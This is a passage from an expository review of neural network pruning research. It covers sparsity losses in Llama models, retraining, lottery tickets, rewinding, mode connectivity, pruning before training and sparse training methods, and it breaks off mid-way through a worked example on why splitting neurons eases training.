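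Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. In Kong and colleagues' tests at 50 percent sparsity, Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.0 points of accuracy and Llama 2 7B lost 4.6. Llama 3.1 70B lost 4.7 points and Llama 2 70B lost 2.2. The larger losses in Llama 3.1 are consistent with longer training making a network use more of its weights, but the two generations also differ in vocabulary, architecture and training text.

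In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens, and pruned both this model and Meta's. With half the weights removed and no retraining, their model lost 3.2 points of accuracy with SparseGPT and 4.3 with Wanda. Meta's model lost 6.5 and 7.0 points, but remained more accurate than theirs.

The perplexity results are less consistent. On one standard text collection, SparseGPT raised the perplexity of Meta's model by 52 percent and that of the less-trained model by 32 percent. With Wanda, the increases were 60 percent for Meta's model and 67 percent for the less-trained one. The two models also learned from different text, so they differ in more than the amount of training. More training probably leaves less to remove, but the evidence comes from comparisons that vary several things at once.

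### Removing whole layers and neurons

Setting scattered weights to zero doesn't change the shape of a network's matrices, and ordinary hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Xu and colleagues found that training on Google's TPU chips ran no faster with half the weights set to zero. Removing half the layers made training 1.9 times as fast, and removing channels made it 1.4 times as fast.

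Scattered zeros can save time and memory with the right hardware or software. Some Nvidia chips can exploit a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Randrianantenaina and colleagues report that, with software written for sparse matrices, a version of Llama 2 7B with 90 percent of its weights removed responds 2.5 times as fast on a consumer graphics card and needs less than a quarter of the memory.

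Structural removal, which takes out whole layers, channels or attention heads, makes a network smaller on any hardware. It does more damage than removing individual weights because it removes useful weights along with useless ones. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models often matched or beat the originals with 10 to 20 percent of their weights set to zero. Earlier work the paper cites found that structurally pruned models often produced incoherent and repetitive reasoning.

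Structural methods can fail completely at higher sparsity. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) tested them at 50 to 99 percent sparsity, and most either produced models with infinite perplexity or could not finish.

No single limit applies to all these cases. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty, 2025) fitted formulas that predict a pruned model's performance from its original performance and the fraction removed. The formulas had the same form across ten models, but their coefficients, which determine how fast performance falls, depended on the task and the pruning method.

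### How much of the recovery comes from retraining?

Xu and colleagues measured accuracy before and after retraining, so the effect of removal can be separated from that of retraining. They removed about half of their own model in several ways and retrained each result on 50 billion tokens. They also trained networks of the same shapes from random weights on the same tokens. The full model averaged 68.6 percent on eight benchmarks, where guessing would average about 34.

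| What they removed | Right after removal | After retraining | From random weights, same 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the layers | 41.5% | 64.4% | 60.7% |
| Channels in every layer | 33.5% | 66.3% | 59.9% |
| Two of every four weights (Wanda) | 56.0% | 66.7% | 61.5% |
| Scattered weights (Wanda) | 64.3% | 68.1% | 61.6% |

With scattered zeros, the network kept most of its accuracy even before retraining. Removing the weights lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and retraining recovered 3.8 of those points. Many of the deleted weights must have contributed little, or contributed something the rest of the network could make up for.

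Removing channels reduced the model's accuracy to chance, so the model had been using them. It regained accuracy only through retraining. The remaining weights still helped, since the network trained from random weights ended 6.4 points lower. But that advantage can disappear. When Xu and colleagues kept only 2 of the 32 layers, the retrained network scored 48.1 percent and the one trained from random weights scored 48.3 percent.

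The table also slightly favors the pruned models, which had trained on 250 billion tokens by the end of retraining, while the full model had trained on only 200 billion. Part of their apparent recovery may come from the extra data, which could have improved the full model too.

More retraining doesn't necessarily close the remaining gap. *TraceNAS* (2026) describes a version of Llama 2 7B with 2.7 billion parameters. It reached 60.7 percent accuracy after 10 billion tokens of retraining, 62.8 after 20 billion and 63.1 after 50 billion. The last figure is still seven points below the original model's.

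### What "no loss" can hide

Removing part of a network can affect its scores on individual tests very differently from its average score. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) reports that removing 25 percent of OLMoE, an open language model, lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 65.3 to 60.8 percent. Its score on one test of logical inference rose by 4 points, while its score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, fell by 9.5 points.

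Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because an answer counts as right whether the model barely prefers it or is almost certain. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) tracked two models as they recovered from 20 percent structural pruning. Accuracy stopped improving after about 10 million tokens, but perplexity kept falling up to 60 million.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied which images networks classify worse after pruning. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each sparsity level, using magnitude pruning to remove weights gradually during training. For every test image, they compared the most common answer among the pruned networks with that of the unpruned ones.

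| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes significantly affected, of 1,000 | Images with a different most common answer, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The smallest of these numbers are probably noise. Hooker and colleagues used a 5 percent significance threshold, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance. Storing the weights with 16 bits, which left accuracy almost unchanged, seemed to affect 58 classes and changed the most common answer for 2,019 images. The effect at 30 percent sparsity was no larger than this. The effects at 70 and 90 percent were clearly larger, and the classes that lost accuracy lost more than the others gained.

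The affected images were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified only 40 percent of them correctly, compared with 77 percent of all test images. In a study, 85 participants judged that 44 percent of the affected images and 9 percent of other images required a choice between very similar categories, such as two kinds of crab. A fifth of the affected images had a wrong label or too little information to identify the object, so not every changed answer is a real loss. But the pruned networks were also more sensitive to blur, noise and unusual photographs, which suggests that the deleted weights had helped with rare and difficult inputs.

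Research on language models has found similar hidden losses. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of compression, which includes both pruning weights and storing them less precisely. These studies found that compressed models lost factual knowledge and became worse at using long texts and at handling less widely used languages. Measuring perplexity can miss failures on questions that require knowledge.

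Gupta and colleagues also show that a component can be active even if removing it has no visible effect. They gave models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Certain attention heads raise the score of the correct name. In a model with 410 million parameters, the researchers switched off enough of these heads to lower the score by half a unit, and the rest of the network then raised it by slightly more than half a unit. Part of this increase came from other heads that normally lower the score and now lowered it less.

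In a model with 12 billion parameters, about three quarters of the loss remained after the same amount of damage. This could still fit with the finding that larger models tolerate pruning better, because Gupta and colleagues compared equal amounts of damage to one mechanism, while Kong and colleagues removed equal fractions of all the weights. A large model could suffer less damage from losing half its weights and still be worse at compensating for the damage it does suffer.

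None of these experiments tests whether a pruned model can learn a new task as well as the original could. The retraining results show only that pruned models can relearn what they did before. If some weights matter mainly for learning, fine-tuning pruned models on new tasks might reveal damage that accuracy and perplexity do not show.

### Why pruning meets only the first test

One-shot pruning applies the removal test directly by deleting weights and checking what the network still does. A network with a moderate number of scattered weights set to zero comes close to passing if the standard is average accuracy, but not if every answer has to stay the same. Retraining makes the test easier to pass because the remaining weights can adjust to compensate for the deleted ones.

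Neither version shows that the deleted weights were needed for learning. That requires the from-scratch test, in which the smaller network may or may not match the pruned one. Xu and colleagues trained their network with fewer channels from random weights on all 250 billion tokens. It reached 67.5 percent accuracy, compared with 66.3 percent for the pruned and retrained network, so reaching that accuracy did not require starting with a larger model.

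*To prune, or not to prune* (2017) recommends training a network five to ten times larger than the one you want and then pruning it. For language models of that period, this gave better results than training dense networks that had more weights than the pruned ones. But those dense networks had different connections, so the comparison doesn't show that the deleted weights were necessary for training the ones that remained.

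*AC/DC on a Budget* (Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that weights can matter for learning while contributing little to the output. It examines a method that repeatedly removes 90 percent of an image network's weights during training and later restores them. Many of the restored weights were close to zero but had large gradients, so changing them would quickly alter the loss. Some then grew enough to be kept in the next round of pruning.

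## Can the pruned network be trained by itself from the start?

A pruned network can often learn by itself if its surviving weights start at the values they had before the full network was trained. When Frankle and Carbin tested this, many of the small networks learned as well as the full one, and some learned faster.

### The lottery ticket experiment

Suppose a network with starting weights θ₀ reaches its lowest loss on held-out examples after j training steps, with test accuracy a. The lottery ticket hypothesis predicts that there is a mask m for which the small network f(x; m⊙θ₀), trained alone on the same examples, reaches its lowest loss after j′ steps with accuracy a′, where:

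- j′ ≤ j, so the small network learns at least as fast,
- a′ ≥ a, so it is at least as accurate,
- m keeps far fewer weights than the full network has.

Frankle and Carbin call such a small network a winning ticket, because its connections happened to draw starting values from which they could learn well. (Their "lottery ticket conjecture", that large networks train well because they contain many possible tickets, is a separate claim.)

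To find a ticket, they used iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest remaining weights, usually 20 percent of them.
4. Reset the other weights to their saved values.
5. Return to step 2, until the network is small enough.

If each round keeps 80 percent of the weights, seven rounds leave about 21 percent and fifteen leave about 3.5 percent. Pruning all at once also found tickets, but they were not as small.

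The first tests used LeNet, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, and three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the best tickets for each network. Speed means the number of steps before the held-out loss reached its lowest point.

| Network | Weights | Fastest ticket | Most accurate ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 266,000 | 1.6 times as fast, with 21% of weights | 0.3 points better, with 13.5% of weights |
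| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times as fast, with 8.8% | 3.4 points better, with 4.6% |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times as fast, with 9.2% | 3.5 points better, with 11.1% |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times as fast, with 15.1% | 3.3 points better, with 26.4% |

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but drew new random initial weights. With 21 percent of LeNet's weights, the ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. The control's accuracy began to fall below the full network's at about this size, while the tickets' accuracy did not until only 2.9 percent of the weights were left.

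Success with the same mask therefore depended on the starting weights, but the failures were mild. With at least 5 percent of LeNet's weights, even the controls eventually classified every training image correctly, though they learned more slowly and did slightly worse on new images. In Conv-2 and Conv-4, a moderately pruned network with fresh weights was at least as accurate as the full network, so the mask alone was enough in those cases.

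Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights did. The tickets therefore did not have the unfair advantage of starting close to their trained values, which would have left them little to learn.

### Trouble with larger networks

The method was less reliable on deeper networks. For VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets at the usual learning rate of 0.1, and resetting the weights worked no better than drawing new ones. At a rate of 0.01, networks with as little as 3.5 percent of the weights came within a percentage point of the full network's accuracy. When they used warmup, raising the learning rate gradually from zero to 0.1 at the start of training, they found winning tickets with only 1.5 percent of the weights.

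Warmup only partly solved the problem for a smaller residual network, which has connections that skip over layers. It let Frankle and Carbin find tickets at a peak learning rate of 0.03, but not at the usual 0.1.

On ImageNet, the original procedure gave almost no benefit. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) pruned ResNet-50 in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. The full network's accuracy was 76.1 percent. The pruned network reached 73.7 percent when trained from its original starting weights and 73.4 percent when trained from fresh ones. A network pruned at random to the same size reached 73.1 percent.

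They solved this by rewinding the surviving weights to their values from step k, early in the full network's training, rather than to their values from before training. With a suitable k, pruned versions of ResNet-50 and of Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, matched the accuracy of the full networks.

### Joining two trained networks by a line

To find out why rewinding helps, Frankle and colleagues measured when a network's training becomes settled. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies and finished training both. The copies saw the images in different random orders and with different random changes, such as shifts or reflections. The researchers then drew a straight line between the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂, and measured the error of the networks along it:

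W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for α between 0 and 1

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a bad network. For example, a network with two neurons can compute x as relu(x) − relu(−x). Its first neuron has an input weight and an output weight of 1, and its second has −1 for both. Swapping the two neurons gives another network that computes x. But averaging the weights of these two networks makes every weight zero, so the output is always zero.

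If the error stays low along the line, the two networks are linearly mode connected, which roughly means they lie in the same valley of the loss landscape. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable if the highest error on the line was less than two percentage points above the average error of the two networks.

Among the full networks, only LeNet was stable from the start. When the others were copied before training, the copies ended up so far apart that the error between them rose to the level of random guessing. These networks and their heavily pruned versions all became stable later.

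| Network and data | Full network stable after | Pruned network stable after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 0% of training | 0% of training |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% | 3.5% |

The pruned networks began to match the full networks' accuracy at almost the same rewinding points where they became stable. The smaller learning rates and warmup that had made the original procedure work also made the pruned networks stable from the start. This is a correlation, and it is clearest in heavily pruned networks. For ResNet-20, the two points coincided only when between 13 and 51 percent of the weights remained.

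A rewound network hasn't trained alone from the start, because the pruned weights were present for the first few percent of training and influenced the values of the weights that survived. Frankle and colleagues therefore don't call these networks winning tickets. For ResNet-50, the results suggest that the pruned weights helped during roughly the first twentieth of training and could then have been removed. But the researchers knew which weights to remove only because they had already trained the full network to the end.

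### Why Liu and colleagues found no benefit

At about the same time, Liu and colleagues reported that a ticket's original weights give no advantage over fresh random ones at the best learning rate. They compared the two directly on CIFAR-10. These are the accuracies after they removed 80 percent of the individual weights in a single step:

| Network | Initial learning rate | Full network | Pruned, original starting weights | Pruned, fresh random weights |
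|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.7% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 91.1% | 90.9% | 89.7% |

The original weights helped only at the lower learning rate. That rate also made the full networks worse, so a ticket that matched the full network at that rate was matching a weaker baseline. The pruned ResNet-50 with fresh weights and the higher rate beat the full ResNet-50 with the lower rate.

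Although the two sets of starting weights gave equal scores at the higher rate, only the pruned VGG-16 matched the full network. Its deleted weights were therefore redundant. The pruned ResNet-50 fell almost two points short with both sets, so it failed the from-scratch test even with its original starting weights.

How well a pruned network learns from fresh starting values also depends on how much was pruned. Frankle and Carbin confirmed that VGG-19 can lose up to 80 percent of its weights and still learn well from fresh values, but the starting values mattered when they removed more. The later study by Frankle and colleagues found that even a randomly pruned VGG-16 can match the full network if more than 17 percent of the weights remain. For ResNet-20, 80 percent had to remain.

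The other major difference is what the researchers removed. When Liu and colleagues removed whole channels, the original starting weights gave no advantage at either learning rate. This makes sense because removing channels leaves an ordinary network with narrower layers. Every channel in a layer starts with random weights drawn in the same way, so there's no reason to expect a particular set of channels to be essential. Removing individual weights leaves an irregular pattern of connections, and training can adjust only the connections that remain.

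On ImageNet, a pruned ResNet-50 did worse when trained from scratch. After Liu and colleagues removed 60 percent of its convolutional weights and retrained it, the network scored 76.1 percent. A network with the same connections but new random weights scored 73.7 percent after the usual number of passes through the data, and 74.9 percent after a longer run.

The same difference appears in language models. Xu and colleagues trained networks with scattered zeros from random weights, and unlike the network with fewer channels, these never caught up, even with all 250 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues think the weight values inherited from the full model are an important part of the pruned networks' advantage, along with the pattern of connections.

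### Starting weights of the wrong size

Some sparse networks fail for a simpler reason, which is that their starting weights are too small. Engineers scale a layer's random starting weights to the number of inputs each neuron has, so that signals neither fade nor explode as they pass through the layers. A neuron with n inputs commonly gets weights with a variance of 2/n. If a mask removes 95 of a neuron's 100 inputs but the remaining weights keep the variance of 2/100, the variance of the neuron's summed input falls to a twentieth of what it should be, and to one four-hundredth after two such layers.

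Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, corrected this by setting n for each neuron to the number of inputs it has left. With 95 percent of the weights removed from a version of LeNet, the correction raised average accuracy from 63 to 97.7 percent, compared with 99.2 percent for the full network. With 80 percent removed from VGG-16 on ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 52 to 62.5 percent. The correction closed more than 90 percent of the gap in accuracy to the full network for LeNet and about 60 percent for VGG-16, so most of the gap came from starting values that were too small rather than from the missing weights.

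The correction made no difference to ResNet-50, which has normalization layers that rescale the signals anyway. With 80 percent of its weights removed, the network trained from random weights reached 70.6 percent accuracy with or without Evci and colleagues' correction, compared with 75.8 percent for a rewound network and 76.8 percent for the full network. So the wrong scale can't explain why the pruned ResNet-50 did worse from random weights than after rewinding.

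### Choosing the mask before training

Tickets would be far more useful if researchers could find them without first training the full network. Several methods aim to do this by scoring the random starting weights. SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient and removes the weights whose products are smallest in magnitude, because removing them should affect the loss least. GraSP aims to keep the weights that let the loss fall quickly. SynFlow uses no training data. It estimates how much each weight contributes to the paths that carry signals through the network, and it is designed to avoid removing every weight in a layer.

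*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods with magnitude pruning after training. The table shows how many weights each method could remove while matching the full network's accuracy.

| Network and data | SNIP, before training | SynFlow, before training | Magnitude, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 59% | 59% | 93.1% |
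| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 89.3% | 79% | 96.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | No better than random pruning | No better than random pruning | 73.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | No better than random pruning | No better than random pruning | 67.2% |

They then tested whether the methods had identified particular weights. In one test, they shuffled the mask within each layer, so that the layer kept the same number of weights in random positions. In another, they kept the mask and drew new starting weights. Neither change reduced accuracy for any of the early methods, and shuffling sometimes improved it. But both changes reduced accuracy for masks from trained networks.

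The early methods had therefore found only how many weights each layer should keep. This helps in some networks. Liu and colleagues used pruning to choose the number of channels in each layer of a VGG network, then trained the resulting network from scratch. It needed only a fifth as many parameters as a network with every layer narrowed equally. In residual networks, where pruning removed similar fractions from every part, the advantage often disappeared.

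The poor results are due partly to the scores and partly to pruning before training. SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning all gave better results when Frankle and colleagues applied them after some training, and their masks then became sensitive to shuffling. But no pruned network matched the full network unless it was pruned almost halfway through training or later, and some never matched it. Rewound tickets do better from an earlier point because their masks use information from the end of training.

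Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, attribute the early methods' shortcomings to scoring each weight separately, since the effect of removing one weight depends on which others remain. Their method freezes the network's weights and gives each one a probability of being kept. It then adjusts all the probabilities together so that the pruned network's outputs stay close to the full network's.

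Methods were compared on ResNet-20 with 1.44 percent of its weights left. The comparison includes the computation for both finding the mask and training the small network.

| Method | Passes through the training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| GraSP | 160 | 62.6% |
| SNIP | 160 | 67.7% |
| SynFlow | 161 | 70.2% |
| Concrete Ticket Search, quick version | 180 | 79.0% |
| Concrete Ticket Search | 320 | 80.3% |
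| Iterative pruning with rewinding | 3,058 | 80.9% |

Arora and Teuscher's Concrete Ticket Search came close to rewinding's accuracy with about a tenth of the computation. Both methods started from weights that the full network had reached after 7.5 passes through the data, so the search avoids a full training run but still needs a short one. At this sparsity, no method comes near the full network's accuracy of about 92 percent. The search clearly beat rewinding only when even more weights were removed. With 99.3 percent removed, it scored 74.0 percent and rewinding scored 68.3 percent.

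### What does a ticket preserve?

A ticket consists of a mask and a set of starting values. The same mask often fails with other starting values, so the starting values matter too.

Part of the reason may be that a mask specifies weights by their position. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, as the example of the two swapped neurons showed. A network with a new random start may learn similar features but place them in different neurons, and a mask from the old network would then remove the wrong connections.

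A ticket also doesn't seem to need its exact starting values. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found that fresh random weights work if they have the same signs as the original ones. They also found that some masks gave a network with random, untrained weights an accuracy of up to 86 percent on handwritten digits and 41 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A mask chosen with knowledge of the trained network can therefore contain part of the solution.

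The signs of the weights may also help explain why fixed masks fail in larger networks. According to *HORST* (Jacobs, Jain and Burkholz, 2026), two studies by Gadhikar and collaborators (2024, 2025) traced the advantage of training the dense network first to sign changes. A weight that starts with the wrong sign has to pass through zero to correct it, and weights in networks pruned before training often fail to do so.

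Nittala and colleagues recorded when each weight in the final network last changed sign under AC/DC, the method that alternately removes and restores weights. Most weights had their final sign by the end of an initial period in which the whole network trained. Most of those that changed later did so while the removed weights were back in the network. This would fit the success of rewinding, because rewound weights have had time to correct some of their signs.

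Evci and colleagues offer the broader explanation that a ticket lets training return to a solution the full network has already found. They compared tickets with the pruned networks that supplied their masks. The tickets started in the same basin of attraction as the pruned solution, the region of the loss landscape from which training leads to that solution. After training, the two networks computed very similar functions. Tickets also did not improve gradient flow, a measure of how much each training step should lower the loss. They performed well without solving the general difficulty of training sparse networks.

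If this is right, tickets are weak evidence that small networks can learn on their own. A ticket learns without the deleted weights, but its mask and starting values guide it towards a solution that the full network found with those weights. Evci and colleagues also note, as a disadvantage, that tickets tend to relearn the same solution instead of finding new ones.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, investigated what this guidance consists of. They trained small networks, mostly with 16 or 32 hidden neurons, to detect whether all four inputs in any of several groups were on. A hidden neuron can detect one such group by giving positive weight to all four inputs, as in relu(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − b). The same neuron can detect other groups too, but they interfere with one another if there are too many.

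In these networks, a mixing layer combines the inputs before they reach the hidden neurons, so the hidden weights look meaningless on their own. Bebchuk and Shavit multiplied them by the mixing layer's weights to recover how strongly each neuron responds to each original input. They found that some neurons already had nearly the right pattern for a group before training. Training completed many of these patterns and abandoned others, especially on neurons that had many of them.

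They describe one run in detail:

| State of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network after training | 97.8% |
| Trained weights, with only the largest 25% kept | 72.5% |
| Same mask, weights reset to their starting values | 85.6% |
| Same mask, after retraining from those values | 96.3% |

The pruned network did better with its starting weights than with its trained ones. Because of the mixing layer, removing a hidden weight changes the neuron's response to many inputs. In this run, the mask happened to create many useful patterns in the untrained network. Masks may work without training in the same way in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

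The retrained network learned the same kinds of pattern as the full network, but often in different neurons. One pattern, for instance, moved from a crowded neuron to a less crowded one. This is compatible with Evci and colleagues' finding, because they compared what the networks compute, and two networks can compute similar functions with different neurons. Bebchuk and Shavit don't claim to have explained tickets in general, and compare their result to a cancer drug that has so far cured only mice.

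### Training sparse networks without the full network

Tickets use a fixed mask, whereas dynamic sparse training starts with a random mask and changes it as the network learns. RigL, one of the best-known methods of this kind, regularly removes the connections with the smallest weights and adds the missing connections with the largest gradients. The number of active weights stays the same.

In Evci and colleagues' tests of ResNet-50 with 80 percent of its weights removed, this recovered more than half of the accuracy that a fixed random mask lost:

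| Training method | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Fixed mask, random starting weights | 70.6% |
| Smaller ordinary network with about as many parameters | 72.0% |
| RigL | 74.4% |
| Rewound ticket | 75.8% |
| Full network | 76.8% |

RigL can match the full network if it trains for five times as many steps. So for this network, much of the benefit of extra weights is that training can choose among more connections, without having to use them all at once. RigL still depends on the full network to decide which connections to add, because it has to calculate gradients for the missing ones.

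Methods that train the full network for part of the time still do better on images than methods that train only a pruned network, such as RigL. Nittala and colleagues compared methods of both kinds on ResNet-50 with 95 percent of the weights removed. The published accuracy was 69.7 percent for RigL and 73.1 percent for AC/DC, which trains the full network part of the time. RigL requires about an eighth as many calculations as ordinary training, and AC/DC about half. Their own method, ARC, also reached 73.1 percent, with about a quarter as many calculations as ordinary training. ARC begins by training the full network, then periodically restores only the removed weights with large gradients instead of all of them.

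The gap was much smaller for a language model. Nittala and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that ended with 80 percent of its weights removed. RigL gave a perplexity of 23.07, AC/DC gave 23.03 and ARC gave 21.25. Training every weight in repeated phases gave AC/DC almost no advantage over RigL. But these are single runs of a small model, and without an unpruned GPT-2 for comparison, we can't tell how much performance each method lost.

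### Are tickets useful?

Frankle and Carbin hoped that tickets would reduce the computation needed for training, but their procedure greatly increases it, because it trains the network fifteen or more times to find one small network. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that tickets have little practical value for this reason. The search is also sensitive to training settings, and even when the search succeeds, ordinary hardware gains little from scattered zeros. Jeffares and van der Schaar quote Frankle, who said in 2023 that he no longer thought people should be working on tickets as a research area.

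Some methods reduce the computation needed to find a ticket. *Linear Mode Connectivity* cites work showing that rewound tickets can transfer between image tasks, so one search could serve several networks. According to Evci and colleagues, this works when a ticket from a large dataset is used on a smaller one, but not the other way round. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) proposes pruning gradually during a single training run instead of retraining repeatedly, though that run still begins with the full network. Repeated retraining is still used where quality matters more than computation, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) says that it consistently finds the strongest sparse networks.

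## Why do extra neurons make training easier?

Good weights for a small network can be hard to find by any method, not just by gradient descent. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1988) studied a network with n inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs +1 if the sum passes a threshold and −1 otherwise. They proved that deciding whether any weights and thresholds fit every example in a given list is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case as n grows.

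Blum and Rivest's proof turns a known hard puzzle into training examples. The puzzle gives a set of items and several groups of those items, and the task is to divide the items between two boxes so that no group ends up entirely in one box. The network has one input per item. Each negative example has a single item's input on, and each positive example has all the inputs of one group on. Another positive example has every input off, and six more examples force the output neuron to turn on only when both hidden neurons are on. If weights fit all the examples, the puzzle can be solved by putting the items whose examples leave the first hidden neuron off in one box and the rest in the other. Anyone who could always train this network quickly could therefore always solve the puzzle quickly.

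This result is about the worst case, and real training data may be much easier. It also concerns threshold neurons, which gradient descent couldn't train anyway because their slope is zero almost everywhere. Adding neurons doesn't always help, since Blum and Rivest found that the problem stays NP-complete with as many as n² hidden neurons if the output neuron can fire only when all of them do.

### When a larger class is easier to search

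Blum and Rivest also give a case where a bigger network does help. Suppose the output neuron fires when exactly one of the two hidden neurons fires. If inputs can take three values, training this network is NP-complete too. Let p(x) and q(x) be the two hidden neurons' weighted sums minus their thresholds. When one is positive and the other negative, the product p(x)q(x) is negative. Multiplying it out gives a weighted sum of single inputs and products of two inputs. A single neuron that receives all those products as extra inputs can therefore compute the same function, and linear programming finds its weights quickly. With 100 inputs, the single neuron has about 5,000 weights, compared with about 200 for the three-neuron network.

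Learning theory has a well-known example with logical formulas. A 3-term DNF formula consists of three terms joined by "or", where each term is a list of conditions joined by "and". Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no fast method can always learn such a formula from examples if its answer must also have three terms. But any such formula can be rewritten. With two terms, the rule is

(a and b) or (c and d) = (a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)

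Three terms work the same way, except that each bracket on the right contains three conditions. This form is called 3-CNF, and it is easy to learn:

1. Write down every possible bracket of three conditions. With d variables, there are at most (2d)³.
2. Go through the positive examples and cross out every bracket that is false for any of them.
3. Join the remaining brackets with "and".

The brackets of the true formula are never false for a positive example, so the learner keeps them all. The resulting formula therefore accepts every positive example and rejects every negative one. However, the number of examples the learner needs grows roughly with d³ instead of d. It may also produce a formula that nobody can turn back into three terms.

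Researchers suspected early on that something similar happens in neural networks. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) lists using a larger network than necessary among the practices that make training work despite the hardness results. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2015) proves that random starting points become more favourable in several respects as the network grows. Safran and Shamir admit that this seems counterintuitive, because training a larger network means searching in more dimensions.

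### Splitting a neuron

The extra dimensions can help because they give training new ways to leave a local minimum. Suppose a network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = a₁·σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘ·σ(wₘ·x)

where σ is a smooth activation function, and training has stopped at a local minimum with a loss above zero. Choose one neuron, with input weights w and output weight a, and replace it with two copies. Both keep the input weights w, but one gets the output weight γa and the other gets (1 − γ)a, for any number γ. The output is unchanged:

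γa·σ(w·x) + (1 − γ)a·σ(w·x) = a·σ(w·x)

The slope of the loss is also still zero. Let r(x) be the rate at which the loss on an example changes as the network's output rises. (If the loss is half the squared error, r(x) is the output minus the correct answer.) At the minimum, the slopes for the original neuron were both zero:

- for the output weight, the average of r(x)·σ(w·x) over the examples,
- for the input weights, a times the average of r(x)·σ′(w·x)·x, where σ′ is the slope of σ.

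The split doesn't change the output, so r(x) stays the same. Each copy's output weight has the same slope as before, which is zero. The slopes for the input weights are the original slopes multiplied by γ for one copy and by 1 − γ for the other, so they are also zero.

This works for every γ, so a minimum of the small network becomes a line of points with zero slope in the larger one. Fukumizu and Amari (1999) proved this in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* and pointed out that such lines can cause plateaus, long periods when the loss hardly falls.

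A point with zero slope can be a minimum or a saddle point, where some directions still lead down, as on a mountain pass. A minimum becomes a saddle if moving the two copies apart can lower the loss.

### An example that can be worked out by hand

Suppose the target is x₁² + x₂², the two inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each neuron squares its weighted sum. One neuron can't compute this target. Its lowest possible mean squared error is 2.67, which it reaches by computing (4/3)x₁² or a rotated version of it.

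Tilting the neuron slightly towards x₂ doesn't help:

(4/3)(x₁ + εx₂)² = (4/3)x₁² + (8/3)εx₁x₂ + (4/3)ε²x₂²

The last term is part of what was missing, but the middle one is unwanted and cancels the benefit. Now split the neuron into two copies with output weights of 2/3 and tilt them in opposite directions:

(2/3)(x₁ + εx₂)² + (2/3)(x₁ − εx₂)² = (4/3)x₁² + (4/3)ε²x₂²

The unwanted terms cancel, leaving the useful one. At ε = ½ the error is down to 1.22, and it can keep falling until the network computes ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)², which is exactly the target. The minimum of the one-neuron network is therefore a saddle in the larger network.

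But this depends on how the output weight was divided. With γ = 2, the copies have output weights of 8/3 and −4/3, which still add up to 4/3. For the unwanted terms to cancel, the second copy now has to tilt twice as far as the first, in the same direction:

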